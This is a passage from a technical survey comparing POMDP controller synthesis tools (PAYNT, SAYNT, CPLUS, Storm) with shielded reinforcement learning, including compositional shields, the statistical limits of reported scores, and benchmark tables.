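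PAYNT's controller has a value below 1 at least partly because the search was incomplete. With hints, PAYNT found a controller with a value of 0.964. Both controllers are memoryless, so the search without hints missed a better controller of the same kind. The model has 4,172 observations. If only a quarter of them offered a choice between two actions, there would already be about 10³¹⁴ memoryless controllers. It is unknown whether a memoryless controller can reach 1 or whether the agent needs memory for that.

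### The learner's perfect score

The learner's 1.0 on Evade can't be compared directly with PAYNT's 0.932. PAYNT's value comes from an exact analysis of the model, whereas the learner's is the best result from a series of tests during training, each with 20 episodes.

Twenty successes in 20 runs don't show that an agent always succeeds. An agent that succeeds with probability p has a probability of p²⁰ of a perfect test. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

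p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

so a single perfect test supports a success probability of at least about 0.86, with 95 per cent confidence. This is below PAYNT's 0.932. An agent exactly as good as PAYNT's controller would pass all 20 episodes about a quarter of the time.

Even the bound of 0.86 is too high, because it assumes a test chosen in advance, whereas Hudák tested the agents every 100 training iterations and reported the best score. The training curves cover about 4,000 iterations, or 40 tests per run. An agent whose success probability stayed at 0.85 throughout would have a 79 per cent chance of at least one perfect score. Allowing for 40 tests lowers the 95 per cent bound from 0.86 to about 0.72, and allowing for several training runs would lower it further.

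Training on Evade was unstable. Hudák describes performance as swinging between very good and very poor within a few iterations, so the best of many scores is a poor guide to the agent a user would have at the end of training.

A better test would be to freeze one agent and run it on fresh episodes. Forty-three successes in a row would support a success probability above 0.932 with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the agent succeeds more than 99.9 per cent of the time, with the same confidence, would take about 3,000 successes in a row. No number of runs can prove that the probability of capture is exactly zero.

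The 0.65 on the large Intercept model is just as uncertain. If it comes from 13 successes in 20 episodes, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.85, which includes the 0.836 that PAYNT reached with hints. Since 0.65 was the best of many tests, the agent's typical performance was probably lower.

The score of 0.65 may not be a success rate. In the training curves, Hudák subtracts the share of episodes that end in a trap from the share that reach the goal, and the table may use the same measure. If so, 0.65 could also mean 16 successes, three failures and one episode that ran out of time. A perfect score means that all 20 episodes reached the goal under either measure.

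### How strong was the learning baseline?

A comparison with shielded learning also depends on how good the learner is. Hudák found that a simple change in how the agent receives its observations made a large difference.

The model checker Storm, which also serves as the simulator, gives each observation an arbitrary number, so observation 2 may have more in common with observation 5,000 than with observation 3. A network that receives only the number has to learn the meaning of each one separately, and the apparent closeness of 2 and 3 can mislead it. One-hot encoding instead uses a long list of zeros with a single one at the position of the current observation. This removes the false similarities, but the encoding still contains no information about which observations are actually alike.

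Hudák instead gave the network the values of the variables the agent can observe. In Evade, these include dx, dy and a variable that indicates whose turn it is. The agent can then apply what it learns in one situation to others with similar values.

Hudák compared the three encodings on the seven-by-seven Intercept model, with 15 training runs of 1,000 PPO iterations for each. Agents that received the variables soon learned a reasonable policy. Agents that received one-hot encodings or plain numbers did little better than choosing at random, and those with plain numbers often did worse.

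Hudák then compared the new agents with Carr and colleagues' published learning curves for Intercept with a view radius of 1, which came from SAC with a recurrent network. Without a shield, Hudák's PPO agent did about as well as their best agent, which had both a shield and the belief support as an extra input, and better than their other SAC agents, including the ones without a shield. Hudák's DQN and DDQN agents were much less stable.

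This match is only approximate. The two projects used different reward functions, so Hudák added 1,000 points for a success and used the performance of a random policy as a common reference. The projects also used different algorithms, so the encoding may not account for the whole improvement. But the result suggests that some of the benefit Carr and colleagues found came from comparing shielded agents with weak unshielded ones. A designer who cares only about the final reward on Intercept may not need a shield.

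A designer who needs a safety guarantee still needs one even with better inputs, and those inputs can help only if the model provides them. Obstacle, for example, has just a few observable variables, which reveal little about the agent's position.

The software also affects training time. Hudák found that Carr and colleagues' program ran its learning functions as ordinary Python code, and that compiling them could make training more than ten times faster. This speedup doesn't affect the result on Evade, where PAYNT finished before training began, but it would matter in any comparison of the total time needed to obtain a trained agent.

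### A like-for-like test

To compare the methods fairly, both need to meet the same safety requirement. For PAYNT, this means adding a constraint to the specification:

maximise P(reach the door), subject to P(capture) = 0

To match the shield's full reach-avoid guarantee, the controller must also reach the door with probability 1, because an agent could satisfy the constraint by hiding forever.

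PAYNT could handle the constraint with its existing methods. A single path to capture, however unlikely, would be a counterexample that rules out every controller making the same choices along it. Heck and colleagues note that PAYNT's counterexample method was developed specifically for constrained problems.

Abstraction refinement would probably be less effective at first. In Evade, an agent that always sees the pursuer can probably avoid it, so the bound that assumes full sight would rule out few controllers until PAYNT had split the families many times. The search could therefore take much longer than the one that produced 0.932, and the order Hudák observed might change.

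PAYNT can also enforce the guarantee indirectly by minimising the expected number of steps to the door. As in the slippery maze, this objective requires the controller to reach the goal with probability one, so if an agent can't escape once caught, the controller must avoid capture completely. Hudák used this objective for the five-by-five Evade model, where PAYNT found a controller that takes 17 steps on average. That controller therefore offers the same kind of guarantee as a shield, though on a model where the agent can see the whole grid.

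If PAYNT's search failed on the seven-by-seven grid, it would be hard to tell why. PAYNT might need more time or memory, or the task might require a controller that randomises, which PAYNT doesn't consider. There is some reason for optimism, because the older method that Junges and colleagues tested found a small winning policy on the six-by-six grid, though that method allows random choices.

The timing needs as much care as the specification. Both programs should run on the same computer, and the test should record three times:

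- when PAYNT finds its first controller that meets the full specification;
- when the winning region first covers the agent's initial belief support, so that training can begin;
- when the shielded agent reaches the door as quickly, on average, as PAYNT's controller.

The first two show which method produces a safe policy sooner, because a shielded agent can already act safely while choosing actions at random. The third shows how long it takes to get a policy that is also efficient. The learner should train several times from different starting points, with the observable variables as inputs, so that one lucky run or a poor encoding doesn't decide the outcome.

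The faster method might not be the better choice for every user. If the designer later changes the rewards, the shield remains valid and only the agent needs retraining, whereas PAYNT has to search again for the best controller. However, PAYNT's controller is simpler to run.

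## Compositional shields for larger environments

Each shield described so far covers a whole model, and Hudák found that computing one was infeasible on grids wider than ten cells. In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), Steven Carr, Georgios Bakirtzis and Ufuk Topcu instead divide the model into parts, compute a shield for each part, and combine the shields while the agent runs. This gave them shields for grids up to 20 cells wide, but the guarantee is weaker because their proof covers avoiding bad states and not reaching the goal.

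### A grid in two parts

Take a grid of eight cells, cut down the middle:

```
1   2  |  3   4
5   6  |  7   8
```

The agent starts in cell 1. The goal is cell 4, and cell 6 is a trap. The agent sees only whether it is in the goal, a trap or neither. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the agent in place. A move into an outer wall has no effect. The line marks the cut and doesn't block the agent.

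The method works as follows:

1. Divide the states into parts that together cover the whole model. Here the left part has cells 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the right part has the others.
2. Add to each part the border cells, which the agent can enter from that part in one move. The left part gains cell 3, and the right part gains cells 2 and 6. In the part's own model, an agent that enters a border cell stays there forever.
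3. Give each part its own reach-avoid specification. Every original bad state stays bad wherever it appears, so cell 6 is bad in both parts. The right part keeps the original goal. The left part doesn't contain it, so its goal is cell 3, the way into the right part.
4. Compute a shield for each part with the method used for a single shield. The computations are independent and can run in parallel.
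5. While the agent runs, track its belief support B for the whole grid. Give each shield the portion of B that lies in its part, and allow only the actions that all of them allow.

If S₁ to Sₙ are the parts without their border cells, the combined shield is

ν(B) = ν₁(B ∩ S₁) ∩ … ∩ νₙ(B ∩ Sₙ)

where a part that cannot contain the agent imposes no restriction.

Suppose the agent goes east twice. Either move may have failed, so it could be in cell 1, 2 or 3.

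| Shield | Possible cells it considers | Actions it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 2 | North, east, west |
| Right | 3 | North, east, south |
| Combined | 1, 2, 3 | North, east |
| Single shield for the whole grid | 1, 2, 3 | North, east, west |

The left shield blocks south because of the trap below cell 2. The right shield blocks west because, in its own model, an agent that enters cell 2 can never get back to the goal. An agent that keeps going east reaches cell 4 in about 3.3 steps on average.

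### When no useful action remains

If the goal moves to cell 7 and a second trap is added in cell 4, each part still has a winning policy. In the left part, the agent goes east until it reaches cell 3, and in the right part it goes south from there. But the agent can't tell when it has crossed into the right part. Once it might be in cell 2 or cell 3, going south risks the trap in cell 6 and going east risks the one in cell 4. The combined shield allows only north, into the wall, so the agent stays safe but never reaches the goal. If hitting a wall also counted as a failure, the left shield would allow only east and the right shield only south, so the combined shield would allow no action.

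A single shield would have revealed this problem before the agent started, because the starting position isn't in the winning region of the whole grid. The computation for the left part misses the problem because its model stops the agent in cell 3, so it no longer matters whether the agent knows it has arrived. Junges and colleagues proved that if the same policy wins from each of two supports, the agent can also win from their union, but here the two supports need different policies.

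Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu prove that the combined shield never allows an action that could lead to a bad state. The proof goes one step at a time. If the agent isn't in a bad state now, every state it could enter next belongs to some part, and that part's shield has already excluded the bad ones. This needs three assumptions:

- The parts cover every state, and each part allows for any starting position inside it.
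- The graph of possible transitions leaves out none of the real ones.
- The supports tracked for the parts add up to the support for the whole model.

The result still holds when the combined shield allows no action, so it doesn't ensure that the agent always has a safe move. The paper describes how to set local goals but doesn't prove that an agent following them reaches the final goal.

The paper also suggests extending a part backwards to include the cells from which the agent enters. In the example, if cell 2 behaved normally in the right part's model, the computation would show that the agent can't win from there. However, the paper's formal definition makes cells outside a part absorbing and rules them out as starting positions.

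Another remedy is to divide the model where the agent can tell which side it is on. For example, if the floor of cell 3 looked different, the agent would know when to turn south. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) train a separate learner for each stage of a task, such as crossing one room. They note that under partial observation, the agent must either recognise the end of a stage from its observations or receive a signal from an external mechanism, which they assume exists. They also require every exit from one stage to be a valid entry to any stage that may follow.

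An exit can be a dead end even if the agent recognises it. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu's method treats a border cell as a local goal if the part beyond it is connected to the final goal, without checking that the agent can continue safely from that cell. Sheng and colleagues' earlier method for online planning, factored shielding, does check this. It first computes the winning region of the room that contains the goal, then works backwards. An exit counts as a local goal only if the next room's winning region contains it. Whenever a room gains a new local goal, the method recomputes that room's winning region and rechecks its neighbours.

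They prove that the joined regions always leave a path to the final goal. But the proof relies on the agent reaching a point where all its possible positions lie in the next room. In the failing example, the agent never reaches that point because it can't rule out that its moves east have failed.

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu do not report how often a combined shield runs out of actions, which depends on the problem. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, measured this in a related setting, where several robots must avoid each other without communicating. Each robot's shield also intersects sets of safe actions, one for each situation it treats as possible. With three robots moving at random on a crowded four-by-four grid, the probability that some shield ran out of actions was 0.41 when the robots could see one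 cell around them and 0.02 when they could see two. A more cautious shield never ran out, but it mostly kept the robots where they were, and all three reached their targets less than 1 per cent of the time.

A designer therefore needs a fallback for when the set of allowed actions is empty. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a predefined action, such as braking or landing, when an agent is outside the winning region, but this helps only if that action is safe.

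### Safe routes that cross between parts

Losing the move west in the first example did no harm, but sometimes the only safe route goes back across a border. Sheng and colleagues give an example with two rooms side by side and a robot that, as before, sometimes slides two cells instead of one. The top row, with obstacles marked X, looks like this:

```
left room       right room
.   a   b   |   c   d   X
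```

Another obstacle is directly below c, so a robot in c can't go south, and if it goes east it may slide into the obstacle beyond d. But it can safely go west into the left room and then east again. From b, it has a 20 per cent chance of sliding two cells and landing in d, from which it can continue to the goal. If it lands in c instead, it can go back and try again.

A single shield finds this route, but factored shielding doesn't. Cell c counts as winning only if the left room's region contains a and b, and a and b count only if the right room's region contains c. The method adds a cell only when that cell already has a safe continuation, so it adds none of the three.

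*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) addresses a similar circular dependency between agents. In its example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination of two 1s is unsafe. If each agent's shield must guard against anything the other might do, both must choose 0, even if the team would earn more reward when the first chooses 1. If the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first can safely choose 1. The method checks all such promises together, so each can depend on the others. It assumes that the agents see the full state, so it would need adapting before it could join the parts of a POMDP.

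### Computation times

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu chose the divisions by hand. They divided Obstacle and Refuel into quadrants, and Evade and Intercept into 16 parts, one for each combination of the agent's quadrant and the other robot's. The table shows the larger models they tested. The size of a part includes its border states.

| Scenario and grid width | States, whole model | Time, single shield | States, one part | Total time, all parts |
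|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 10 | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, 20 | 401 | Timeout | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, 10 | 1,201 | 816 s | 651 | 150 s |
| Refuel, 16 | 4,609 | Timeout | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Evade, 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Evade, 10 | 16,391 | Timeout | 7,121 | 1,609 s |
| Evade, 16 | Timeout | Timeout | 14,501 | 9,601 s |
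| Intercept, 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
| Intercept, 16 | 49,235 | Timeout | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

The single-shield computation finished on 11 of the paper's 16 models, and the compositional method finished on all 16. On the models in the table above where both finished, dividing the model made the computation 4 to 11 times faster. Dividing saved little time on the smallest models, and on the six-by-six Obstacle grid it increased the time from one second to two.

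In Refuel, computing shields for the four quadrants of the eight-by-eight grid took 24 seconds in total, while computing a single shield for the whole grid took 109 seconds. The saving comes from the smaller size of each quadrant. A quadrant has 270 states, the same number as the whole six-by-six grid, for which a single shield took 6 seconds.

The limit that Hudák met therefore seems to come mainly from computing one shield for the whole model. Dividing the model raises the limit but doesn't remove it, because the parts grow with the grid. On the largest Evade grid, each part has more states than any whole model for which a single shield could be computed, and the computation took nearly three hours. Smaller parts would be faster to solve but would create more borders, where actions and routes can be lost.

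According to the abstract, the method keeps agents safe in environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than other approaches can handle. The table doesn't show a difference that large in the number of states. The largest model with a printed state count has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest model a single shield could handle. The table gives no count for the 16-by-16 Evade grid, but if the number of states grows with the fourth power of the width, the grid would have about 107,000, roughly ten times the single-shield maximum. The claim might hold for belief supports, which the paper doesn't count.

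Sheng and colleagues achieved a gain of that size on one scenario, Rocks. Within a one-hour limit, they could compute a single shield for a model with 4,157 states but not for one with 37,000. Factored shielding handled 1.2 million states, and the robot entered no unsafe state in ten runs. The effect on rewards was mixed. With the better of their two planning methods, factored shields gave an average return of 761 on a nine-by-nine Refuel grid, compared with 905 for a single shield, but they did slightly better than a single shield on the smallest Rocks model.

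Perception errors, as well as size, can limit the use of shields. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) study agents that use a neural network to interpret their sensors. They argue that a shield based on belief supports can be too conservative to be useful for these agents, because it ignores how likely each misreading is. Dividing the model wouldn't solve this, since the shield for each part would still treat rare and common misreadings alike.

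### Learning with combined shields

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu also trained agents on the four scenarios. Agents with combined shields never violated safety, during or after training. The violation counts for the unshielded agent are identical to those from the earlier experiments on six scenarios, so they are probably reused, but the success rates are new:

| Training condition | Successful runs during training | Successful runs after training |
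|---|---|---|
| No shield | 25% | 40% |
| Single shield | 90% | 95% |
| Combined shields | 75% | 95% |

Agents with combined shields succeeded less often during training than agents with a single shield, and on small grids they needed slightly more data to learn. In some of the unsuccessful runs, the combined shield may have left the agent no useful action, but the paper doesn't report how those runs ended.

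On grids too large for a single shield, agents with combined shields clearly outperformed unshielded ones. Dividing the task also sped up training. A learner that always began at the original start needed about 3,500 episodes to converge, while one that could also start inside the other parts needed about 2,000. It could practise the later stages without first completing the earlier ones.

This kind of training follows the framework of Neary and colleagues, which also sets a target success probability for each stage. For example, if an agent must cross three rooms with an overall success probability of 0.95, it is enough for each learner to succeed with probability 0.983. If one learner falls short, the framework raises the targets for the others or plans a route that avoids the difficult room.

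Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu compared their method only with a single shield and an unshielded learner, not with PAYNT or any other synthesis tool. The results on Refuel suggest that shielding could outperform PAYNT on larger grids. Computing the combined shields for the 16-by-16 grid took 860 seconds, whereas PAYNT failed almost completely on a 20-by-20 grid in Hudák's ten-minute tests. But the grids and computers differed, and a shielded agent would still have to learn the long route to the goal.

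## SAYNT and CPLUS: synthesis guided by beliefs and by sampling

PAYNT's trouble with the 20-by-20 Refuel grid fits a pattern from the first tests of its POMDP search. In 2022, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared PAYNT with belief-based solvers in the model checkers Storm and PRISM. PRISM produced no result for the first four models below, so the table lists only Storm and PAYNT.

| Model | States | Observations | Aim | Storm | PAYNT |
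|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks 12 | 6,553 | 1,645 | Fewest steps | 20 in 230 s | 42 in 3 s |
| Hallway | 61 | 23 | Fewest steps | 19.2 in under 1 s | 14.9 in 156 s |
| Drone 4-1 | 1,226 | 384 | Highest probability | 0.79 in under 1 s | 0.87 in 120 s |
| Drone 4-2 | 1,226 | 761 | Highest probability | 0.92 in 1,902 s | 0.97 in 611 s |
| Refuel 6 | 208 | 50 | Highest probability | 0.67 in under 1 s | 0.67 in 170 s |

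On Rocks 12, PAYNT's controller takes more than twice as many steps as Storm's. The model has 1,645 observations, and even a memoryless controller needs an action for each, which explains much of the gap. Storm instead starts from the agent's initial belief and works forward through the beliefs that can follow it. Extra observations make this easier because each one narrows down where the agent could be; in Rocks, only four states share an observation on average.

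A model with only a handful of states can still be hard for a belief-based solver. If moves can fail, each step may produce a belief the agent has never held before, so there can be infinitely many beliefs. A controller with two or three nodes doesn't have to distinguish between these beliefs, which gives PAYNT an advantage on such models.

PAYNT can find good controllers even for models with many observations. It did so for the Drone models using incomplete search, and the controller it found for Drone 4-1 needs no memory.

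Storm overtook PAYNT on Hallway in the 2023 experiments of *Search and Explore*. Within one second, Storm found a controller that takes 13.1 steps, and with more time it found one that takes 12.55. PAYNT's default search reached only 15.5. Storm's version or settings had probably changed, so the 2022 figures understate what belief-based solvers can do.

### Exploring beliefs up to a cut-off

Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024), in *Advances in SAYNT*, use a three-state model to show how Storm handles an infinite set of beliefs. One can picture the model as an agent waiting for a parcel it can't see. Each time the agent waits, the parcel arrives with probability 0.5 if it hasn't already. The agent can open the letterbox only once, and earns a reward of 1 if the parcel is there.

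After n waits, the parcel has arrived with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which is also the expected reward for opening the letterbox at that point. Waiting once more always increases the expected reward, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing, so no policy is optimal.

Storm explores the beliefs up to some depth. It gives each belief just beyond that depth, on the frontier, a cut-off value, which is the reward that some simple policy would earn from there. Suppose Storm explores the beliefs after zero, one and two waits. The frontier is then the belief after three waits, when the parcel has arrived with probability 0.875. If the simple policy is to open the letterbox immediately, the cut-off value is 0.875. Storm solves the resulting finite model and finds that the agent should wait three times and then open the letterbox.

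This value is exact for the policy Storm has built, and no optimum can be lower. But it depends on how good the simple policy is. SAYNT, which *Search and Explore* introduced, replaces the simple policy with a controller from PAYNT. The cut-off value of a frontier belief b is then

V(b) = max over n of Σ b(s) · p(s, n)

where the sum runs over the states s, and p(s, n) is the reward the controller earns if it takes over in state s and memory node n.

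Suppose PAYNT has found a controller with two nodes. In node A it waits and moves to node B, where it opens the letterbox.

| Starting node | Reward if the parcel isn't there yet | Reward if it is there | Value at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 · 0.5 + 0.875 · 1 = 0.9375 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.125 · 0 + 0.875 · 1 = 0.875 |

Node A has the higher value, so the combined controller waits three times, switches to node A, waits once more and opens the letterbox. It earns 0.9375, whereas PAYNT's controller alone would earn 0.5. Without Storm, PAYNT would need a controller with five nodes to match this.

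### How the two tools help each other

SAYNT also passes information from Storm to PAYNT. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. PAYNT searches for 60 seconds, starting with memoryless controllers.
2. Storm explores beliefs for 10 seconds and uses PAYNT's best controller to value the frontier.
3. Storm solves the finite model, and SAYNT turns the solution into a controller. This has one node for each explored belief, plus PAYNT's nodes for use beyond the frontier.
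4. If this controller is at least as good as PAYNT's, SAYNT counts how many different actions Storm's policy uses at each observation. It then gives PAYNT at least that many memory nodes for the observation.
5. PAYNT searches again, first among controllers that use only the actions in Storm's policy and then among the rest. Storm later resumes its exploration where it left off.

The loop runs until time is up, and the user can take the best controller found so far at any point.

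Step 4 is only a rule of thumb. In the parcel example, Storm's policy uses two actions, so SAYNT would give PAYNT two nodes, but waiting longer requires more nodes for counting. If PAYNT finishes searching a family before its time limit, SAYNT raises the minimum number of nodes per observation.

*Search and Explore* illustrates the benefit to PAYNT with another tiny model, whose best controller has three nodes. PAYNT alone had to search about 20 billion candidates, and the full-sight policy that guided it included a pointless action in one state. It found the best controller after 105 model-checking runs and took 545 in all to prove that no three-node controller is better. Storm solves this model easily because only nine beliefs are reachable. With Storm's policy as a guide, PAYNT found the best controller after 23 runs, and the total number of runs fell by a factor of ten.

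As with Hudák's hints, PAYNT may run out of time before it reaches the controllers that use other actions. Exploring more beliefs can also slow PAYNT down, because a more detailed policy may use more actions at each observation and so require more memory.

SAYNT can also reduce the memory a controller needs by letting the next node depend on the next observation as well as the current one. In a small example, the best two-node controller of this kind takes 12 steps, while the best ordinary two-node controller takes 14. An ordinary controller would need at least four nodes to match the 12 steps. Allowing this dependence gives SAYNT more controllers to search through, which usually slows the search considerably, so the option is off by default.

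### SAYNT's results

The table shows the best value each tool found within 15 minutes and how long SAYNT took to find its best value. The last column gives a separately calculated limit that no policy can beat.

| Model | States | Aim | PAYNT | Storm | SAYNT | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel 20 | 6,834 | Highest probability | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.24 in 386 s | 0.99 |
| Drone 8-2 | 13,000 | Highest probability | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.96 in 247 s | 0.99 |
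| Network 3-8-20 | 17,000 | Lowest cost | 11.04 | 10.27 | 10.0 in 742 s | 4.31 |
| Lanes+ | 2,741 | Least time | 8,223 | 18,870 | 4,805 in 173 s | 4,805 |
| Hallway | 61 | Fewest steps | 15.54 | 12.55 | 12.55 in 263 s | 11.5 |
| Rocks 12 | 6,553 | Fewest steps | 42 | 20 | 20 in 235 s | 17.8 |

On Drone 8-2, much of the gain comes from better cut-off values. Storm alone reached 0.68 after 101 seconds. With a PAYNT controller that took 28 seconds to find, Storm reached 0.96 after three seconds of exploration. On Refuel 20, Storm also helped PAYNT, raising its result from below 0.01 to 0.19 with one second of exploration. SAYNT's final value of 0.24 is slightly above the 0.214 that Hudák obtained by giving PAYNT hints from a trained agent, though the time limits and computers differed.

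The largest improvement is on Lanes+, but the SAYNT team designed this model to be too hard for either PAYNT or Storm alone. In its main component, an agent has to cross three lanes of eight positions each. It sees only which lane it is in, and the action that moves it to the next lane depends on its position. The best controller needs eight nodes to track the position, which gives PAYNT about 10⁴³ candidates, while Storm has only a finite number of beliefs to explore. The full model chains 100 copies of this component to larger versions of two small examples, one hard for Storm and the other hard for PAYNT.

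SAYNT adds nothing on some models. On Rocks 12, it only matches Storm's result and takes 235 seconds, compared with Storm's 15. Storm's result there depends on a computationally intensive refinement of the cut-off values, which leaves PAYNT's controller with nothing to improve.

The loop produces two controllers, one from Storm and one from PAYNT, and their sizes differ greatly. *Search and Explore* measures size by the number of entries needed to store a controller's actions and memory updates. On the database model Query-s3, Storm's controller achieves a reward of 511.3 with about 7,700 entries, while PAYNT's achieves 509.5 with only 26. The performance gap is wider on Lanes+, where the smaller controller has 34 entries instead of 8,100 but takes 6,591 time units instead of 4,805. SAYNT also needs only a quarter to a third as much computer memory as Storm alone, which quickly reached the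 64 GB limit.

### How far the results may be from the best

Like PAYNT, SAYNT returns controllers whose values are exact for the model. It usually doesn't prove that no better policy exists. Lanes+ is an exception, because SAYNT's value there equals a bound that no policy can beat. On Refuel 20, by contrast, the best possible probability could lie anywhere between 0.24 and 0.99.

Part of this gap may arise because PAYNT tries to find the controller that does best from the start of the task, and the controller it passes to Storm may therefore do badly from a belief on the frontier. In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues tried searching for controllers that start from frontier beliefs, giving priority to beliefs whose upper and lower bounds were farthest apart. In preliminary tests, the upper bounds took a lot of computation and brought little benefit.

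*Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) describes a solver that follows one promising sequence of beliefs at a time instead of expanding them layer by layer. It maintains both an upper and a lower bound, so it can narrow the gap from both sides. It kept improving its policies after layer-by-layer solvers had stalled for lack of memory. On Refuel models, however, beliefs form many loops, and its search could go very deep without making progress.

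The comparison also depends on whether future rewards count less than immediate ones. SAYNT treats them equally, which suits tasks where the agent must eventually reach a goal. In a preliminary test with common discount factors, SARSOP, an established belief-based solver, beat SAYNT on most benchmarks. SAYNT did better on models with many reachable beliefs when the discount factor was very close to one.

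### Learning a small controller from an existing policy

SAYNT uses a belief-based policy to guide PAYNT's search. In *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies*, Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) skip the search and learn a controller directly from such a policy. They adapt L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for reconstructing a finite automaton from queries about its behaviour. Their method needs only a policy that gives an action for a sequence of observations.

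The example is a two-by-two grid where the agent has to reach the bottom right cell. The two cells on the left look alike, and each move fails half the time. Storm's policy is a table that covers only the first two observations. It goes right from a left-hand cell and down from the top right one. The learned controller repeats these choices for as long as necessary, so it also covers histories missing from the table.

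The method builds a controller, compares it with Storm's policy, and refines it wherever the two disagree. If Storm's policy has no reliable action at some point because exploration stopped there, the method can either choose at random among the actions the controller already uses for that observation or pick whichever action makes the controller smallest.

The learned controller can improve on the original policy. In a 101-state model designed to be hard for Storm, Storm's policy had an expected cost of 3,009. The learned controller has one node and a cost of 98, which equals PAYNT's result. On Refuel 20, learning raised the probability of success from 0.14 to 0.23 with three nodes. On a larger Hallway model, the method reduced 4,517 belief states to 12 nodes with no loss of reward, although the reward was already very low.

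On some models, however, one of the fillings produced a controller that might never reach the goal. Since learning usually takes less than a second, Bork and colleagues suggest trying both fillings and keeping the better controller.

They list seven models for which their method produced a controller and PAYNT ran out of time. One of these is Rocks 12, but in the SAYNT experiments PAYNT found its 42-step controller for that model in under a second. PAYNT therefore probably timed out before finishing its searches, and may still have found controllers. The learned controller for Rocks 12 takes 38 steps, far from the 20 that Storm can achieve. On Lanes+ and Drone 4-1, the learning method itself ran out of time, while PAYNT found controllers for both. On Query-s3, PAYNT's controller earned 487, compared with 416 for the best learned one.

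### CPLUS: learning from a planner and a model checker

CPLUS, which *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* introduced in May 2026, also builds on L*. Unlike the 2024 method, it doesn't need a complete policy in advance, because it queries a planner for individual actions as it goes. It also checks the controller against the specification, whereas the earlier method checks whether the controller agrees with an existing policy.

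The planner is DESPOT, which samples possible futures after a given history and returns the action that looks best. The specification requires the agent to avoid bad states forever with a probability above some threshold α. DESPOT works with rewards, so CPLUS gives it a reward of −1 for entering a bad state and 0 for everything else. If λ is the discount factor, then

P(always safe) = 1 + lim E[discounted reward] as λ → 1

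The experiments use a discount factor of 0.95, so a disaster 50 steps away counts about 8 per cent as much as an immediate one. The planner's advice may therefore be poor on tasks where the danger is many steps away.

In the main example, a robot has to stay safe on a grid four cells wide and three high. It starts at the left end of a row of four grey cells, and a blue cell lies above the rightmost one. Red cells are bad, and so is leaving the grid. The robot sees only the colour of its cell, and each move fails with probability 0.1. The threshold is 0.7.

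CPLUS first queries the planner about the start and the next grey observation. The planner returns "go right" both times. The simplest controller that fits these results has one node and always goes right.

Storm then checks this controller. Four successful moves in a row take the robot off the grid, which happens with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. This exceeds the 0.3 that the specification allows, so Storm returns the path as a counterexample. CPLUS searches this path for a point where the planner would have acted differently, and finds one at the fourth grey observation, where the planner recommends going up.

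CPLUS now needs to distinguish between histories that looked the same before. It does so by comparing the planner's actions over three further grey observations:

| Grey observations before | Planner's next three actions |
|---|---|
| 0 | Right, right, right |
| 1 | Right, right, up |
| 2 | Right, up, up |
| 3 | Up, up, up |

The four rows differ, so each becomes a memory node. The new controller goes right three times and then alternates between the last grey cell and the blue one. The probability that all three moves to the right succeed is 0.9³ = 0.729, and after that the robot can stay safe forever. Storm confirms that the controller exceeds the threshold, and CPLUS returns it.

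### What CPLUS guarantees

Storm checks every controller before CPLUS returns it, so the controller meets the specification even if the planner's advice was bad. CPLUS stops at the first controller that passes, so it does not look for the best one.

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* also proves that CPLUS will find a controller if the planner's answers follow a policy that exceeds the threshold by some margin and needs only finite memory. If the planner's policy isn't good enough, CPLUS may find no disagreement along the counterexample and report failure. If the policy needs infinite memory, CPLUS may never stop. Neither outcome shows that the task is impossible.

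If some policy exceeds a safety threshold, a policy with finite memory can exceed it too, as with reaching a goal. The proof uses the set W of beliefs from which the agent can stay safe with probability one, the same kind of region that a shield computes for safety alone. The risk outside W never falls below a fixed minimum, so an agent that stays safe forever almost certainly reaches W. A finite controller can follow the original policy until reaching W is likely enough, then switch to a safe policy inside W, which also needs only finite memory.

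The threshold has to be below 1, so a user can't require CPLUS to rule out bad states completely, the way a shield does. The user could set the threshold to 0.99 and then use a model checker to check whether the controller's actual probability is 1.

### CPLUS against PAYNT and Storm

In the experiments, CPLUS and PAYNT had ten minutes per model. CPLUS used either DESPOT as the planner or a policy that Storm computed in advance. In the hallway models, a robot that can't tell the cells apart has to reach a certain place. In the card games, a player repeatedly draws a card from a small deck and puts it back, and has to work out which card is missing or duplicated.

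| Model | States | Threshold | CPLUS with DESPOT | CPLUS with Storm | PAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short hallway | 16 | 0.99 | 78 s | 49 s | 1.4 s |
| Longer hallway | 24 | 0.99 | 69 s | 43 s | None found |
| Hallway with 50 moves right | 154 | 0.99 | 139 s | 23 s | None found |
| Missing card, 5 cards | 306 | 0.5 | 45 s | 16 s | None found |
| Duplicate card, 4 cards | 197 | 0.5 | 225 s | 184 s | None found |
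| Duplicate card, 5 cards | 356 | 0.5 | None found | None found | None found |
| Refuel | 270 | 0.5 | 5 s | 1.5 s | 0.07 s |
| Rocks | 332 | 0.5 | 33 s | 16 s | 0.05 s |

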